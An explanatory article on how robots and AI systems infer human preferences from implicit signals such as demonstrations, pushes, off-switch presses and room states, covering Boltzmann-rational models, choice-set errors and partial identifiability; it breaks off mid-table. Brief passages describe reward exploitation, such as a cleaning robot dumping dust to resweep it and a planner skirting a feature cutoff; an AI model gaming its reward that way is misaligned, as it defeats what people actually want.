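# Learning What People Want from Implicit Signals

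## What does it mean to learn what someone wants without being told?

Learning from implicit signals is an area of machine learning and robotics in which a system infers what a person wants from evidence they didn't give as an instruction, a rating or an answer. Examples include how someone arranges a room, pushes a robot's arm aside or rewords a request to a chatbot. The research arose because nobody can write down everything that matters to them about a task, and a machine that works from an incomplete list may ruin whatever the list leaves out.

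A robot carries coffee to its owner across a table with a laptop on it, and the owner has never told it to keep the cup away from the laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes how this can go wrong even when the owner teaches the task by hand. The owner guides the arm across the table a few times, concentrating on keeping the cup level and not hitting anything, and sometimes passes far from the laptop and sometimes close to it. Afterwards the robot holds the cup upright but carries it far too close to the laptop. The demonstrations are equally consistent with an owner who doesn't care about the laptop and one who cares a good deal but had too much else to think about.

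People can apparently know what they want and still fail to show it. Merker and colleagues ran the task on a real robot arm with 12 people, who had all been told beforehand that the mug should stay away from the laptop and from people. When the robot only asked for more demonstrations, its estimate of what they wanted got slightly worse on average, by 0.018 on a scale where 1 is the gap between the worst and best routes. When the robot named what it was unsure about, the estimate improved by 0.021. These are small effects in a small study, but the difference between the two conditions was clear.

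### From observation to behaviour

The robot starts with observations, the data it receives, such as camera images, joint angles and object positions. For a chatbot, the observation would be a conversation log. Raw images are a poor basis for judging routes because most of what they contain, such as the grain of the table, doesn't matter to anyone. So a part of the robot's model called the encoder turns the observations into a representation, an internal description of the scene that researchers write as φ. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* that people also simplify, attending to what matters for the task and ignoring the rest. Problems arise when the robot's representation differs from the person's.

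A feature is one aspect of the situation that a representation records. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) defines the laptop feature as max(0.3 − d, 0), where d is the horizontal distance in metres between the robot's hand and the laptop. The feature is 0.25 at 5 centimetres and zero at 30 centimetres or more.

A reward function then scores situations, or courses of action, by how much the person wants them. The simplest kind multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the robot can take a direct route of 1.0 metre, which brings the cup within 5 centimetres of the laptop, or a detour of 1.3 metres that stays clear of it. A route's score is minus its length, minus w times the laptop feature at the nearest point, where w is how much the owner minds the cup being near the laptop. If w is 0, the direct route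 scores −1.0 and the detour −1.3, so the robot goes direct. If w is 2, the direct route scores −1.5 and the detour still scores −1.3, so the robot takes the detour. The two routes score the same when w is 1.2.

If we delete the laptop feature from φ, the robot goes straight past the laptop whatever the owner wants, and further evidence about the owner's wishes will not help, because there is no longer a w to adjust. The same holds for every downstream method, meaning any later learning or planning step, such as the route planner, that works from φ and not from the raw data. The chain runs from observation to representation to reward to behaviour, and an early omission carries through to the end.

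### Intention, preference and value

"What the owner wants" can refer to an intention, a preference or a value. An intention is the particular outcome the owner is after at the moment, which here is coffee on the desk. A preference is a ranking, and here the owner ranks the slow route round the laptop above the fast route past it. A value is a lasting standard that supports many such rankings. If the laptop is on loan from a friend, the value might be taking care of other people's property.

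Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes finer distinctions, separating instructions, expressed intentions, preferences revealed by behaviour, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, interests, and values. A machine can satisfy one of these without satisfying another. Gabriel's "values" are explicitly moral and concern what the machine ought to do. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines a value in terms closer to everyday choice, as a criterion that someone applies for its own sake when choosing.

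The distinction matters when the situation changes. If the laptop is replaced with a handwritten letter, a ranking of routes around laptops doesn't help the robot, but the standard behind the ranking would protect the letter too. *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a comparable case for language models. A user is uncomfortable sharing their real-time location and asks for a way to keep their family updated. A service that sends a location pin on each arrival satisfies the stated preference literally, but it also builds a log of everywhere the user has been, which a person concerned about privacy would probably not want.

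Preferences are still useful. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences carry information about those things and can stand in for them. But we still have to infer which value is behind a preference. The owner may be protecting a friend's property, or may just have an unsaved document open. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says that work on alignment rarely addresses the difference between values and preferences, even though they form a hierarchy.

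### Three senses of "implicit"

People's behaviour can reveal wishes they haven't stated. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes this as information that people "leak". If the owner shoves the robot's arm aside as the cup nears the laptop, the shove changes that trip, but it is also evidence of what the owner wants on every later trip. Someone who hits the off switch in a panic gives evidence that the robot was about to do something very bad. Even an empty room can hold evidence of what people want. Someone lined up the shoes by the door, and probably put the coaster at the far end of the table from the laptop on purpose.

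Other wishes go unsaid because they seem too obvious to mention. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example, in which a woman named Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to add that it should not break the vase on the way. Such wishes are easy to forget because the world already satisfies them. Alice has been walking around the vase, and it is still whole.

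Requests to AI agents also leave many requirements unstated. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space, but certainly does not mean current projects or files without a backup. The best of the 16 models they tested met all the requirements in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. This figure is a poor guide to how often agents fail in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed.

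*FDE-Gym* (2026) tests agents on delivering a working system to a sponsor and lets them question the people involved. On the same 20 tasks, three leading models scored between 0.73 and 0.82 with the constraints written out, and between 0.39 and 0.62 when they had to find the constraints themselves. Scores fell by 0.28 on average, even though the agents asked many more questions. Making the request vague and then misleading lowered scores by only another 0.04, which is within the margin of error, so most of the measured drop came from the unstated constraints.

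Finally, some wishes are unclear even to the person who has them. The coffee drinker may have no view on whether the arm should pass in front of the screen until it does so while they are in the middle of a sentence. *DimSteer* (2026), which describes a writing tool, makes the same point about writers, who may not realise they want a message to be warmer or less deferential until they see the option.

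Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, tested this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten of its features. All of them asked for examples or an explanation for at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after examples and 75% after explanations. This measure is generous, since any non-empty answer counted, and it doesn't show whether an example uncovered a preference or created one. Saracay and colleagues lean towards creation. They also built a shopping test with simulated customers whose preferences develop during the conversation. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the customer's full preferences from the start. When the customer began with only a few preferences and had five turns of conversation to develop the rest, the model and customer together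 found the right item 27.6% of the time. Past behaviour can't reveal a preference that doesn't exist yet, so the system has to help the person form one.

### Learning a reward from behaviour and from comparisons

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches, by trial and error, for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and infers the reward function. Gabriel quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 definition of it as "the problem of extracting a reward function given observed optimal behaviour". In the coffee case, the method compares the routes the owner demonstrated with routes the owner could have taken, and looks for weights under which the demonstrated ones score well. Since nobody demonstrates perfectly, many versions assume only that people choose better routes more often than worse ones. Bobu and colleagues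 argue that imitating the owner's movements would copy the mistakes too and work badly when circumstances change, whereas a reward function is meant to capture why a route was good and can still apply after the laptop has moved. Inferring a reward function requires an assumption about how people act and a lot of data. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that it is hard for the method to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate what they would like a machine to do.

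Learning from comparisons requires less of the teacher. The robot shows two routes and the owner picks one. The system adjusts its reward function until the chosen routes tend to score higher than the rejected ones, and reinforcement learning then uses those scores to train the robot's behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the idea to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. Developers of language models later adopted it under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A comparison is an explicit answer rather than an implicit signal, but it doesn't include the reasons for the choice. An owner who picks the second route has not said whether the reason was the laptop, the tilt of the cup or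 the length of the wait, and a person who prefers one chatbot answer may have liked its accuracy or only its tone.

Both methods therefore have to assign a reason to a choice, and they can only use reasons that φ can express. A designer can choose the features by hand, which keeps them easy to understand and lets the robot learn from little data, but no designer will think of everything. Alternatively, a neural network can learn φ from data, as language models do. The designer then doesn't have to list the features, but the learned features are hard to inspect and may have nothing to do with what people care about. Other methods mix the two approaches. Merker and colleagues, for example, gave a language model a list of eight candidate features and had it pick those that a typical person would consider necessary for the task. The aim was to keep the laptop, the person, the height above the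 table and the tilt of the cup, and to drop the apple, the bowl, the fork and the marker pen.

### What makes a representation reliable

Here, a representation is reliable if it captures what matters to the person, leaves out what would mislead, and keeps working for new tasks, for new people and under optimisation. Irrelevant features can mislead because a robot may treat a coincidence as a preference. For example, if an apple happens to lie beside the laptop in every demonstration, the robot may learn to avoid apples. In the simulations in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), just pulling the weights of irrelevant objects towards zero improved on the standard way of learning from comparisons.

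The other demands concern what happens after training. The same robot may have to carry soup tomorrow, or work for a neighbour who minds about the rug. "Under optimisation" means that a planner searches for whatever scores highest, which leads it to cases where a high score doesn't match what the person wants. Bobu and colleagues cite the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for the amount of dust it collects, which does best by dumping dust on the floor and sweeping it up again. The laptop feature can also be exploited, because it drops to zero at 30 centimetres. A planner looking for the shortest permitted route will move the cup right along that line, and at full speed if φ does not record speed.

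Four problems make this kind of learning unreliable. First, behaviour is ambiguous. Gabriel notes that any given behaviour is optimal under many different reward functions. Second, models of people are wrong, so a system that assumes its owner is perfectly attentive will mistake a careless pass by the laptop for indifference. Third, the features a system uses can be wrong. In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a robot encounters the laptop in a new position, feels its owner push it, and wrongly learns to stay away from a vase. Fourth, people's actions don't always match their wishes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of a person who clicks on a link without gaining anything from it or expressing anything they value.

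## How does behaviour become evidence about what a person wants?

A robot's arm can sense a push, but the push is evidence about what the person wants only if we assume something about why people push. Jeon and colleagues make the same assumption about every kind of behaviour, which is that a person chooses an action over others they could have taken and tends to choose actions with better results. They call this reward-rational implicit choice. The choice is implicit because usually nobody has listed the options, and the person may not have thought of it as a choice.

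### Options, outcomes and probabilities

To interpret an action this way, a designer needs a choice set, C, which contains everything the person could have done, and a grounding function, ψ, which turns each option into something a reward function can score. For example, a reward function scores what the robot does, so it can't directly score a person pressing the off button. ψ maps the button press to the robot standing still, which the reward function can score.

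The probability that a person with reward function r picks option c is then

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. This is the Boltzmann-rational model. Because of the exponential, a modest advantage in reward can make an option much more likely, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 0, the person picks at random. As β grows, the person almost always picks the best option.

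Psychologists and economists also use this formula, and Jeon and colleagues offer a justification for it. Herbert Simon argued that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average. Many patterns of choice fit that description, and the Boltzmann formula is the one with the highest entropy, so it assumes nothing else about the person. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. The formula is therefore a sensible default for a designer who knows nothing else about how someone errs, but the argument doesn't show that people err this way.

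With only two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is the usual model for comparisons:

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r₁ − r₂)))

Only the difference between the two scores matters. In the coffee example, the detour scores 0.2 higher than the direct route for an owner who minds about the laptop (w = 2), and 0.3 lower for an owner who doesn't (w = 0). If β is 10, the owner who minds picks the detour with probability 0.88, and the owner who doesn't picks it with probability 0.05.

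The robot can now work backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

The new probability of a reward function is proportional to its old probability times the probability that someone with that reward function would have made the observed choice. If the robot starts with even odds and the owner picks the detour, the probability that the owner minds about the laptop rises to 0.95. With β at 1 it rises only to 0.56, because score differences of 0.2 or 0.3 then have little effect on what people pick. The size of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every score by ten and dividing β by ten leaves all the predictions the same.

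A robot can combine several observations by multiplying their probabilities, and each observation can have its own choice set, grounding and β. Multiplying is valid only if the observations are independent given the reward function.

### Comparisons, demonstrations and pushes

Jeon and colleagues write out the choice set and grounding for nine existing kinds of feedback, four of which are enough to show the pattern.

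| Behaviour | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two routes | The two routes on offer | The chosen route itself |
| Demonstrating a route | Every route the person could have demonstrated | The demonstrated route itself |
| Pushing the arm | Every push the person could have given | The planned route, bent to pass through the point where the push moved the arm |
| Switching the robot off | Press the switch, or do nothing | Pressing: the route so far, then standing still. Doing nothing: the rest of the planned route |

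A demonstration usually carries more information than a comparison because the person passed over more alternatives. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world containing a rug and a goal. When a person compares two routes that both reach the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug, the robot can rule out reward functions that favour the rug, but it learns nothing about the goal. A demonstration that reaches the goal also shows that the goal matters, since many of the routes the person could have demonstrated never reach it.

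The size of the choice set is also a practical problem. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that a demonstration has to be compared with a very large, possibly infinite, set of options, so a program can't add them all up. One way around this is to treat the demonstration as a series of choices, one action at a time. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues do this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), and argue that it is also more realistic when chance affects what happens next, because nobody can then choose a whole route in advance.

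Physical corrections need a more elaborate grounding. Robot controllers have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance: the arm may give way, but once the person lets go it returns to its old plan, and the person has to push again. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat the push as information about the rest of the task. The difficulty is that a push affects the route at only one moment. If the robot moved just that point, it would get a route with a spike in it, which is surely not what the person had in mind. So their method spreads the change to the neighbouring points and keeps the two ends fixed, which gives a smoothly bent route. The robot then compares the bent route with the one it had planned:

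new weights = old weights + α · (Φ(bent route) − Φ(planned route))

Here Φ adds up each feature along a route, and α sets the step size. If the owner pushes the cup away from the laptop, the laptop feature has a lower total on the bent route, so the robot adjusts its weights to penalize being near laptops more. It then replans the rest of the trip. In an illustration by Losey and colleagues, a push away from one obstacle also makes the robot stay farther from a second obstacle it hasn't reached yet.

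People don't push very precisely, though. Someone who pulls the cup down towards the table may also tilt it by accident, and the update above would treat the tilt as intentional. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a version that assumes each push is about a single feature and updates only the feature that the push changed most. Someone who wants to change two things then has to make two corrections. In their first study with a real robot arm, participants taught the robot the task by pushing it, and preferred robots that learned from their pushes.

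### Switching the robot off

An off switch gives a robot only one bit of information, but that bit can be useful. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) contrasts a person who presses the switch with a bolt of lightning that disables the robot. Lightning is equally likely to strike whether the robot's plan is good or bad, but a person is more likely to press the switch when the plan is bad, so a press is evidence about the plan.

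Suppose the robot is considering two hypotheses about what its owner wants. Under hypothesis A, carrying on scores −4, perhaps because the coffee is about to spill on the laptop. Under B, carrying on scores +1. Stopping scores 0 under both. With β at 1, the owner presses the switch with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4)) = 0.982 if A is true, and with probability 1 / (1 + exp(1)) = 0.269 if B is true. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the probability of A after a press is 0.982 / (0.982 + 0.269), or about 0.79.

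With β at 0.2, the owner presses with probability 0.690 under A and 0.450 under B, so a press raises the probability of A only to about 0.61. The same press is weaker evidence here because the robot expects this owner to press by mistake more often.

A press also doesn't show what the robot should have done instead. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on simulated comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, and found that stops clearly identified bad situations but gave little information about good ones. Stops did help when combined with other feedback. In one grid world, adding them raised the score from 95.0 to 100 for demonstrations and from 58.8 to 70.6 for ratings, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a robot that learns from the true reward. Part of the gain may come from having more feedback. When Baur and colleagues held the total amount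 fixed, a single informative type of feedback often beat a mixture in the grid worlds.

The robot can learn more if the owner had other ways to intervene. If the owner could have pushed the arm but switched the robot off instead, probably no push would have helped. Jeon and colleagues call the choice of how to intervene a meta-choice, and tested it in a simulation where every available correction led through lava. A robot that took account of the unused corrections became more confident that lava was bad. But when the person hadn't weighed one kind of intervention against another, assuming they had led the robot to worse conclusions.

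### How reliable is the person?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. If the toddler presses a big red off switch, the car learns next to nothing about its driving. In the formula above this means a β close to 0, which leaves the odds between A and B where they were. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define β the other way round, so in their paper a high value means an unreliable person.)

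Adults also vary in how reliable they are, and the same adult may be good at comparing routes and bad at steering a robot arm. Many researchers still set β to 1 or use another fixed value for everything. Ghosal and colleagues instead measured β by telling people which reward function to aim for, collecting 20 responses, and finding the β that best explained them. In simulations with very noisy behaviour, a robot using the measured β learned much better than one that assumed 1, and about as well as one that knew the true value. Measuring β also helped with feedback from real people, whose errors don't follow the Boltzmann formula exactly.

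A designer who has to guess β should guess low, because setting it too high does more harm than setting it too low. A robot with a low β just stays unsure for longer, whereas one with a high β treats a slip as a deliberate choice. The probability the robot gives to the slip under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as β rises. If the person never slips, the true reward function fits the data as well as any other, whatever β the robot assumes.

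A single β per person is still crude. *Asking Smarter Questions* gives each feature its own β on each question and sets it to 0 for features the robot assumes the person won't attend to, so that a choice the person makes while thinking about the laptop doesn't count as evidence about the tilt of the cup. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, varying β with each comparison according to how reliable the answer is likely to be.

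Without such adjustments, a reward model can treat people as indifferent when they were only inattentive. If people choose each of two chatbot answers about equally often, the standard model rates the answers as about equally good. But an even split may only mean that people didn't look closely enough to see the difference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies this case, in which people have limited attention for each comparison.

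The Boltzmann model also assumes that the person has a settled reward function. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that the model describes someone who fails to get what they want, rather than someone still finding out what they want. A person trying a robot for the first time is probably doing some of both.

### Reading preferences from a room

A robot can sometimes learn what people want without seeing them do anything. Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, give the example of walking into a room and finding an elaborate house of cards. You would be careful not to knock it over, even if you had never seen one before. Someone must have built it, and they wouldn't have gone to so much trouble without caring about the result.

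Shah and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm. The robot sees the room once, as it is when the robot arrives. For each candidate reward function, the algorithm considers everything that a Boltzmann-rational person might have done beforehand, and adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end with the room in its present state:

P(room | r) = Σ P(past | r)

It then looks for the reward function that makes the room most likely. If Alice had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it. If she hadn't cared, she would probably have knocked it over while crossing the room. The intact vase is most likely if she was taking care to avoid it. But the room would look the same whether or not she liked walking on carpets, so in principle it gives no evidence either way.

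In Shah and colleagues' simulated vase experiment, a robot that followed only Alice's instruction walked straight over the vase. With the new algorithm, the robot learned a negative weight for broken vases and went around it. It also learned a small positive weight for carpets, because Alice's likely routes from her known starting point mostly crossed them. When the robot didn't know where she had started, it considered many more routes, and the weight on carpets fell to almost zero.

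A robot can spare the vase without inferring anything about Alice. Shah and colleagues also tested one robot that avoided changing anything and another that avoided making any state of the room unreachable, and both left the vase alone. The new algorithm did better when the right behaviour involved some change. In a room with a moving toy train, the robot that avoided change immediately broke the train to keep it in place. In another test, a basket held two apples and the robot had no instructions. Only the robot with the new algorithm inferred that it should pick more apples.

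These results depend on strong assumptions. Shah and colleagues gave the robot an exact model of how each action changes the world (the dynamics) and chose the features by hand. Without the dynamics, it's hard to tell whether a person caused some aspect of the room or it would have been that way anyway.

The robot also had to assume a time horizon, the length of time Alice had been acting before it arrived. If the assumed time is too short, the robot learns little, because one or two actions could have served many goals. If it is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid, since the longer a vase has survived, the stronger the evidence that someone was protecting it. But the robot gets worse at learning what to do, because someone who has picked only two apples in a hundred steps doesn't seem to care much about apples.

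Alice also needs to have had a chance to break the vase. In one test the vase stood well away from her route but directly on the robot's, and the robot broke it. The robot did better when it was uncertain where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she might have broken the vase. It therefore took the intact vase as evidence that she wanted it unbroken, and walked round it. The algorithm also can't detect wishes that are satisfied without anyone's effort, such as the wish for oxygen in the air.

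Listing every possible past is feasible only in very small worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version that samples likely pasts. One neural network learns the features from random movements. Another predicts which action led to the present state, and a third predicts what the state was before that action. The program alternates these two predictions to simulate backwards from the present. It then simulates forwards from the earlier state, acting as someone with the currently estimated reward function would. If the current estimate is that Alice wants the vase broken, the forward runs break it but the backward runs can't, because they start from an intact vase. The program then shifts its estimate towards the features in the backward runs and away from those in the forward runs, until the two sets of features match.

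Lindner and colleagues tested this on simulated bodies. Given ten snapshots of a "cheetah" running forwards, the program learned to run and scored 6,917, while a program trained on the true reward scored 13,236. A much simpler method, which rewards states that resemble the snapshots, did about as well at running forwards and better at running backwards, where it scored 12,829 to the first program's 7,917.

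Simulating the past helped more when a snapshot defined the task less clearly. From a single snapshot, the program learned roughly how to balance the cheetah on its front leg, though the cheetah sometimes fell over. The simpler method didn't learn anything similar. Lindner and colleagues judged the balancing by watching videos. The snapshots also included how fast each joint was moving, which a photograph of a room would not show. On a pendulum task, the program averaged 335 out of 1,000 from ten snapshots, compared with 3 for the simpler method, but the spread suggests that only one of the program's three runs succeeded.

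In all these tests, the "person" was a program that really had been optimising a reward function. Preferences are harder to infer in real homes. Lindner and colleagues mention Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that took the mess as his preference would be wrong. Most homes also have more than one occupant, and the state of the home may be a compromise that nobody would have chosen alone.

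### When the robot is wrong about the options

Suppose the coffee drinker guides the arm straight past the laptop. If the robot's model includes the detour as an option, and β is 10, the probability that the owner doesn't mind about the laptop rises from 0.5 to 0.89. But if a chair was blocking the detour, the owner would have taken the direct route with probability 1 under either hypothesis, and the probability should have stayed at 0.5. The robot would then be wrong, despite observing the route and applying the formula correctly, because its model included an option the owner didn't have.

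*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The cheaper packet was on the shelf, but the shopper didn't notice it, so it wasn't effectively part of their choice set.

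To see how much such mistakes matter, Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes through four grid worlds with lava in them, and gave the robot the wrong set of options. They measured regret, which is how much worse the robot behaved than it would have with the right set. The median regret was 0 for every kind of error they tested, but a few mistakes were very damaging. When the robot's set contained all the person's options plus a better one that the person didn't have, the average regret was 0.228. When the robot's set contained a better option but lacked some of the person's real ones, the average was 2.059 and the worst case was 24.7.

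In that worst case, the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants. For example, a person might have only two routes available, both long and both through lava, and pick the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's list leaves out the rejected route, and the other routes on it are all shorter with less lava, the person seems to have picked the worst option, and the robot concludes that they like long routes through lava.

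Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards assuming a large choice set, because this complete reversal can't happen if the set includes all the person's real options and the person had more than one. The peanut mistake still can, because it comes from assuming too many options. The evidence for the advice is also limited. In most of their simulations they drew the choice sets at random, but real people overlook options for particular reasons. In a separate test with a more realistic bias, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, and the robot again learned a badly wrong reward function.

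### What silence is worth

When a person has an off switch, not pressing it is also a choice, so it too can be evidence. In the calculation above, with β at 1, if the owner watches the robot and doesn't press the switch, the probability of hypothesis A falls from 0.5 to 0.02, a bigger change than a press would cause. A robot that reasons this way soon becomes almost certain that its owner approves.

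But the owner may have been in another room. Someone who can't see the robot or reach the switch will do nothing whichever hypothesis is true. If there is only a 10% chance that the owner was watching and within reach, silence lowers the probability of A only to 0.48. A press would still raise it to 0.79, because only someone who could reach the switch can have pressed it. Doubt about whether the owner was there therefore makes silence much weaker evidence but leaves the evidence from a press unchanged, assuming that the owner's absence has nothing to do with whether the plan is good.

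Models of stopping often assume that the person is paying attention. Ghosal and colleagues assume that the person sees the robot's whole planned route and picks the best moment to stop it. Baur and colleagues allow for a slower supervisor, who becomes more likely to stop the robot as its mistakes build up. If a recording ends without a stop, they conclude only that the supervisor hadn't stopped the robot yet. Their model allows for someone who is patient or slow to react, but not for someone who has left the room.

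The vase far from Alice's route raises the same problem, because leaving it intact doesn't show that she cared about it if she never went near it. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could check its assumed choice set with the person. When the signal is silence, it might be enough to record whether anyone was there to object.

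## Why does the same behaviour fit many different wishes?

In the coffee example, the robot had only two reward functions to compare when the owner chose the detour, because a designer had ruled out all the others in advance. A robot that considers every possible reward function will find that a great many fit whatever the owner does, and that some still fit after years of watching. This problem is called partial identifiability, and how much harm it does depends on where the robot later uses the reward function it has picked.

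### Different rewards, same behaviour

Doubling every route's score, or adding 3 to it, doesn't change which route is best. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat this kind of ambiguity as harmless because the person's order of preference stays the same.

Potential shaping alters a reward function much more and still doesn't affect which behaviour is best. It gives each state a number h, called its potential, and adjusts the reward for every step from a state s to a state s′ by an action a:

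R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · h(s′) − h(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Suppose someone moves between a kitchen and a desk, gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends at the desk, and has a discount factor of 0.9. If the kitchen has a potential of 5 and the desk a potential of 0, the rewards change like this:

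| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| Kitchen to desk | 1 | 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 |
| Stay at the desk | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Desk to kitchen | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |

The best plan under the shaped rewards is still to go to the desk and stay there, even though these rewards seem to describe someone who loves walking to the kitchen and hates leaving it. For a person starting in the kitchen, shaping lowers the value of that plan from 10 to 5 and the value of staying in the kitchen from 0 to −5. Every plan that starts in the kitchen loses exactly 5, so the order of the plans doesn't change. This is because the potential a person gains on entering a state is subtracted when they leave it, so only the potential of the starting state is left over.

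Economists who study sequences of choices have the same problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that no analysis of the data can distinguish between two reward functions that predict exactly the same data.

Chance adds more ambiguity. If a vending machine gives coffee or tea with equal probability, someone who scores each drink at 1 expects a reward of 1 from pressing the button. Someone who scores coffee at 101 and tea at −99 also expects 1, so the two people press the button equally often. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this S′-redistribution. The rewards for an action's possible outcomes can change as long as their average stays the same, and outcomes that never happen can have any reward.

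Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which reward functions predict the same behaviour under each of three common behavioural models. Two of these are the Boltzmann-rational model and the maximal causal entropy model, which describes someone who wants reward but also prefers plans that leave room for random variation. They might take a direct train over a slightly faster journey with several connections, because mistakes matter less on the direct route. For both models, two reward functions predict the same behaviour if and only if they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

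The third model assumes that people always act optimally, and under it far more wishes fit the same behaviour. An owner who always takes the best route never shows whether the second-best is nearly as good or much worse. Mistakes are informative because people make them more often when they do little harm. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which even a systematic bias helps. A rational person near a hole walks away from it whatever the rewards, but an optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals where that reward is.

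### Watching people in more than one setting

Skalse and Abate showed that all the reward functions that fit a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour rank every possible way of behaving in the same order, provided the environment stays the same. A robot can therefore use any of them in the environment where it learned them.

Suppose the vending machine gives coffee only 49% of the time. The person who scores both drinks at 1 still expects 1. The person with scores of 101 and −99 expects −1 and should stop pressing the button. A robot that had inferred the second set of scores would stop fetching drinks for someone who likes both.

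A small change in the discount factor can do the same. If we raise the kitchen's potential from 5 to 200, the best plan at a discount factor of 0.9 is still to sit at the desk. But a robot that plans with these shaped rewards and a discount factor of 0.89 will leave the desk and stay in the kitchen for good. With the original rewards and a discount factor of 0.89, it would stay at the desk.

Skalse and Abate proved that such cases exist whenever the odds or the discount factor differ at all between the two settings, except in environments where actions make no difference. Two reward functions that fit the same behaviour in the first setting can rank behaviours in nearly opposite orders in the second. This is a worst case, and a sensible learning method may never pick a hypothesis as strange as a kitchen with a potential of 200 when nothing else is worth more than 1. The theorem shows only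 that the observed behaviour isn't enough to rule it out.

Seeing the person in a second setting can help tell these wishes apart. At a machine that gives coffee 90% of the time, the person who scores both drinks at 1 still expects a score of 1, while the person with the extreme scores expects 81 and presses the button much more eagerly. Two machines with different odds are enough to work out the two unknown scores. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a general theorem from 2022 along these lines. If the environments differ enough, meaning that their transition probabilities are linearly independent, the learned reward works in new environments even if the robot never determines it completely.

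If rewards can depend on the state where a step ends, observing behaviour under different transition probabilities doesn't reveal potential shaping, because the potentials of intermediate states cancel whichever path the agent takes. For the same reason, this shaping is harmless unless the discount factor changes.

### When the person may be irrational

So far the person has been choosing well, or at least making mistakes of a known kind. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption. They describe a person as two parts, a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. The behaviour is a policy π, meaning what the person would do in every situation, and the two parts fit the policy if

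p(R) = π

The argument assumes that the observer already knows the person's complete policy and can predict their behaviour perfectly, so watching them for longer or in new environments won't help it work out what they want.

Even so, any reward function R fits the behaviour, because there is a planner that ignores R and simply outputs π. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a robot meant to help does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

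If someone eats cake every evening, most people would say that the person likes cake, would also like to be healthy, and gives too much weight to immediate pleasure. Armstrong and Mindermann list three much cruder explanations, which they call degenerate, that fit the behaviour just as well.

| Planner | Reward function | The cake eater, on this account | What a helpful robot would do |
|---|---|---|---|
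| Indifferent (p_π): follows π whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and eats cake anyway | Anything, since nothing matters |
| Greedy (p_g): takes the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π: 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | Wants to do exactly what they do, including eating the cake | Make sure there is always cake |
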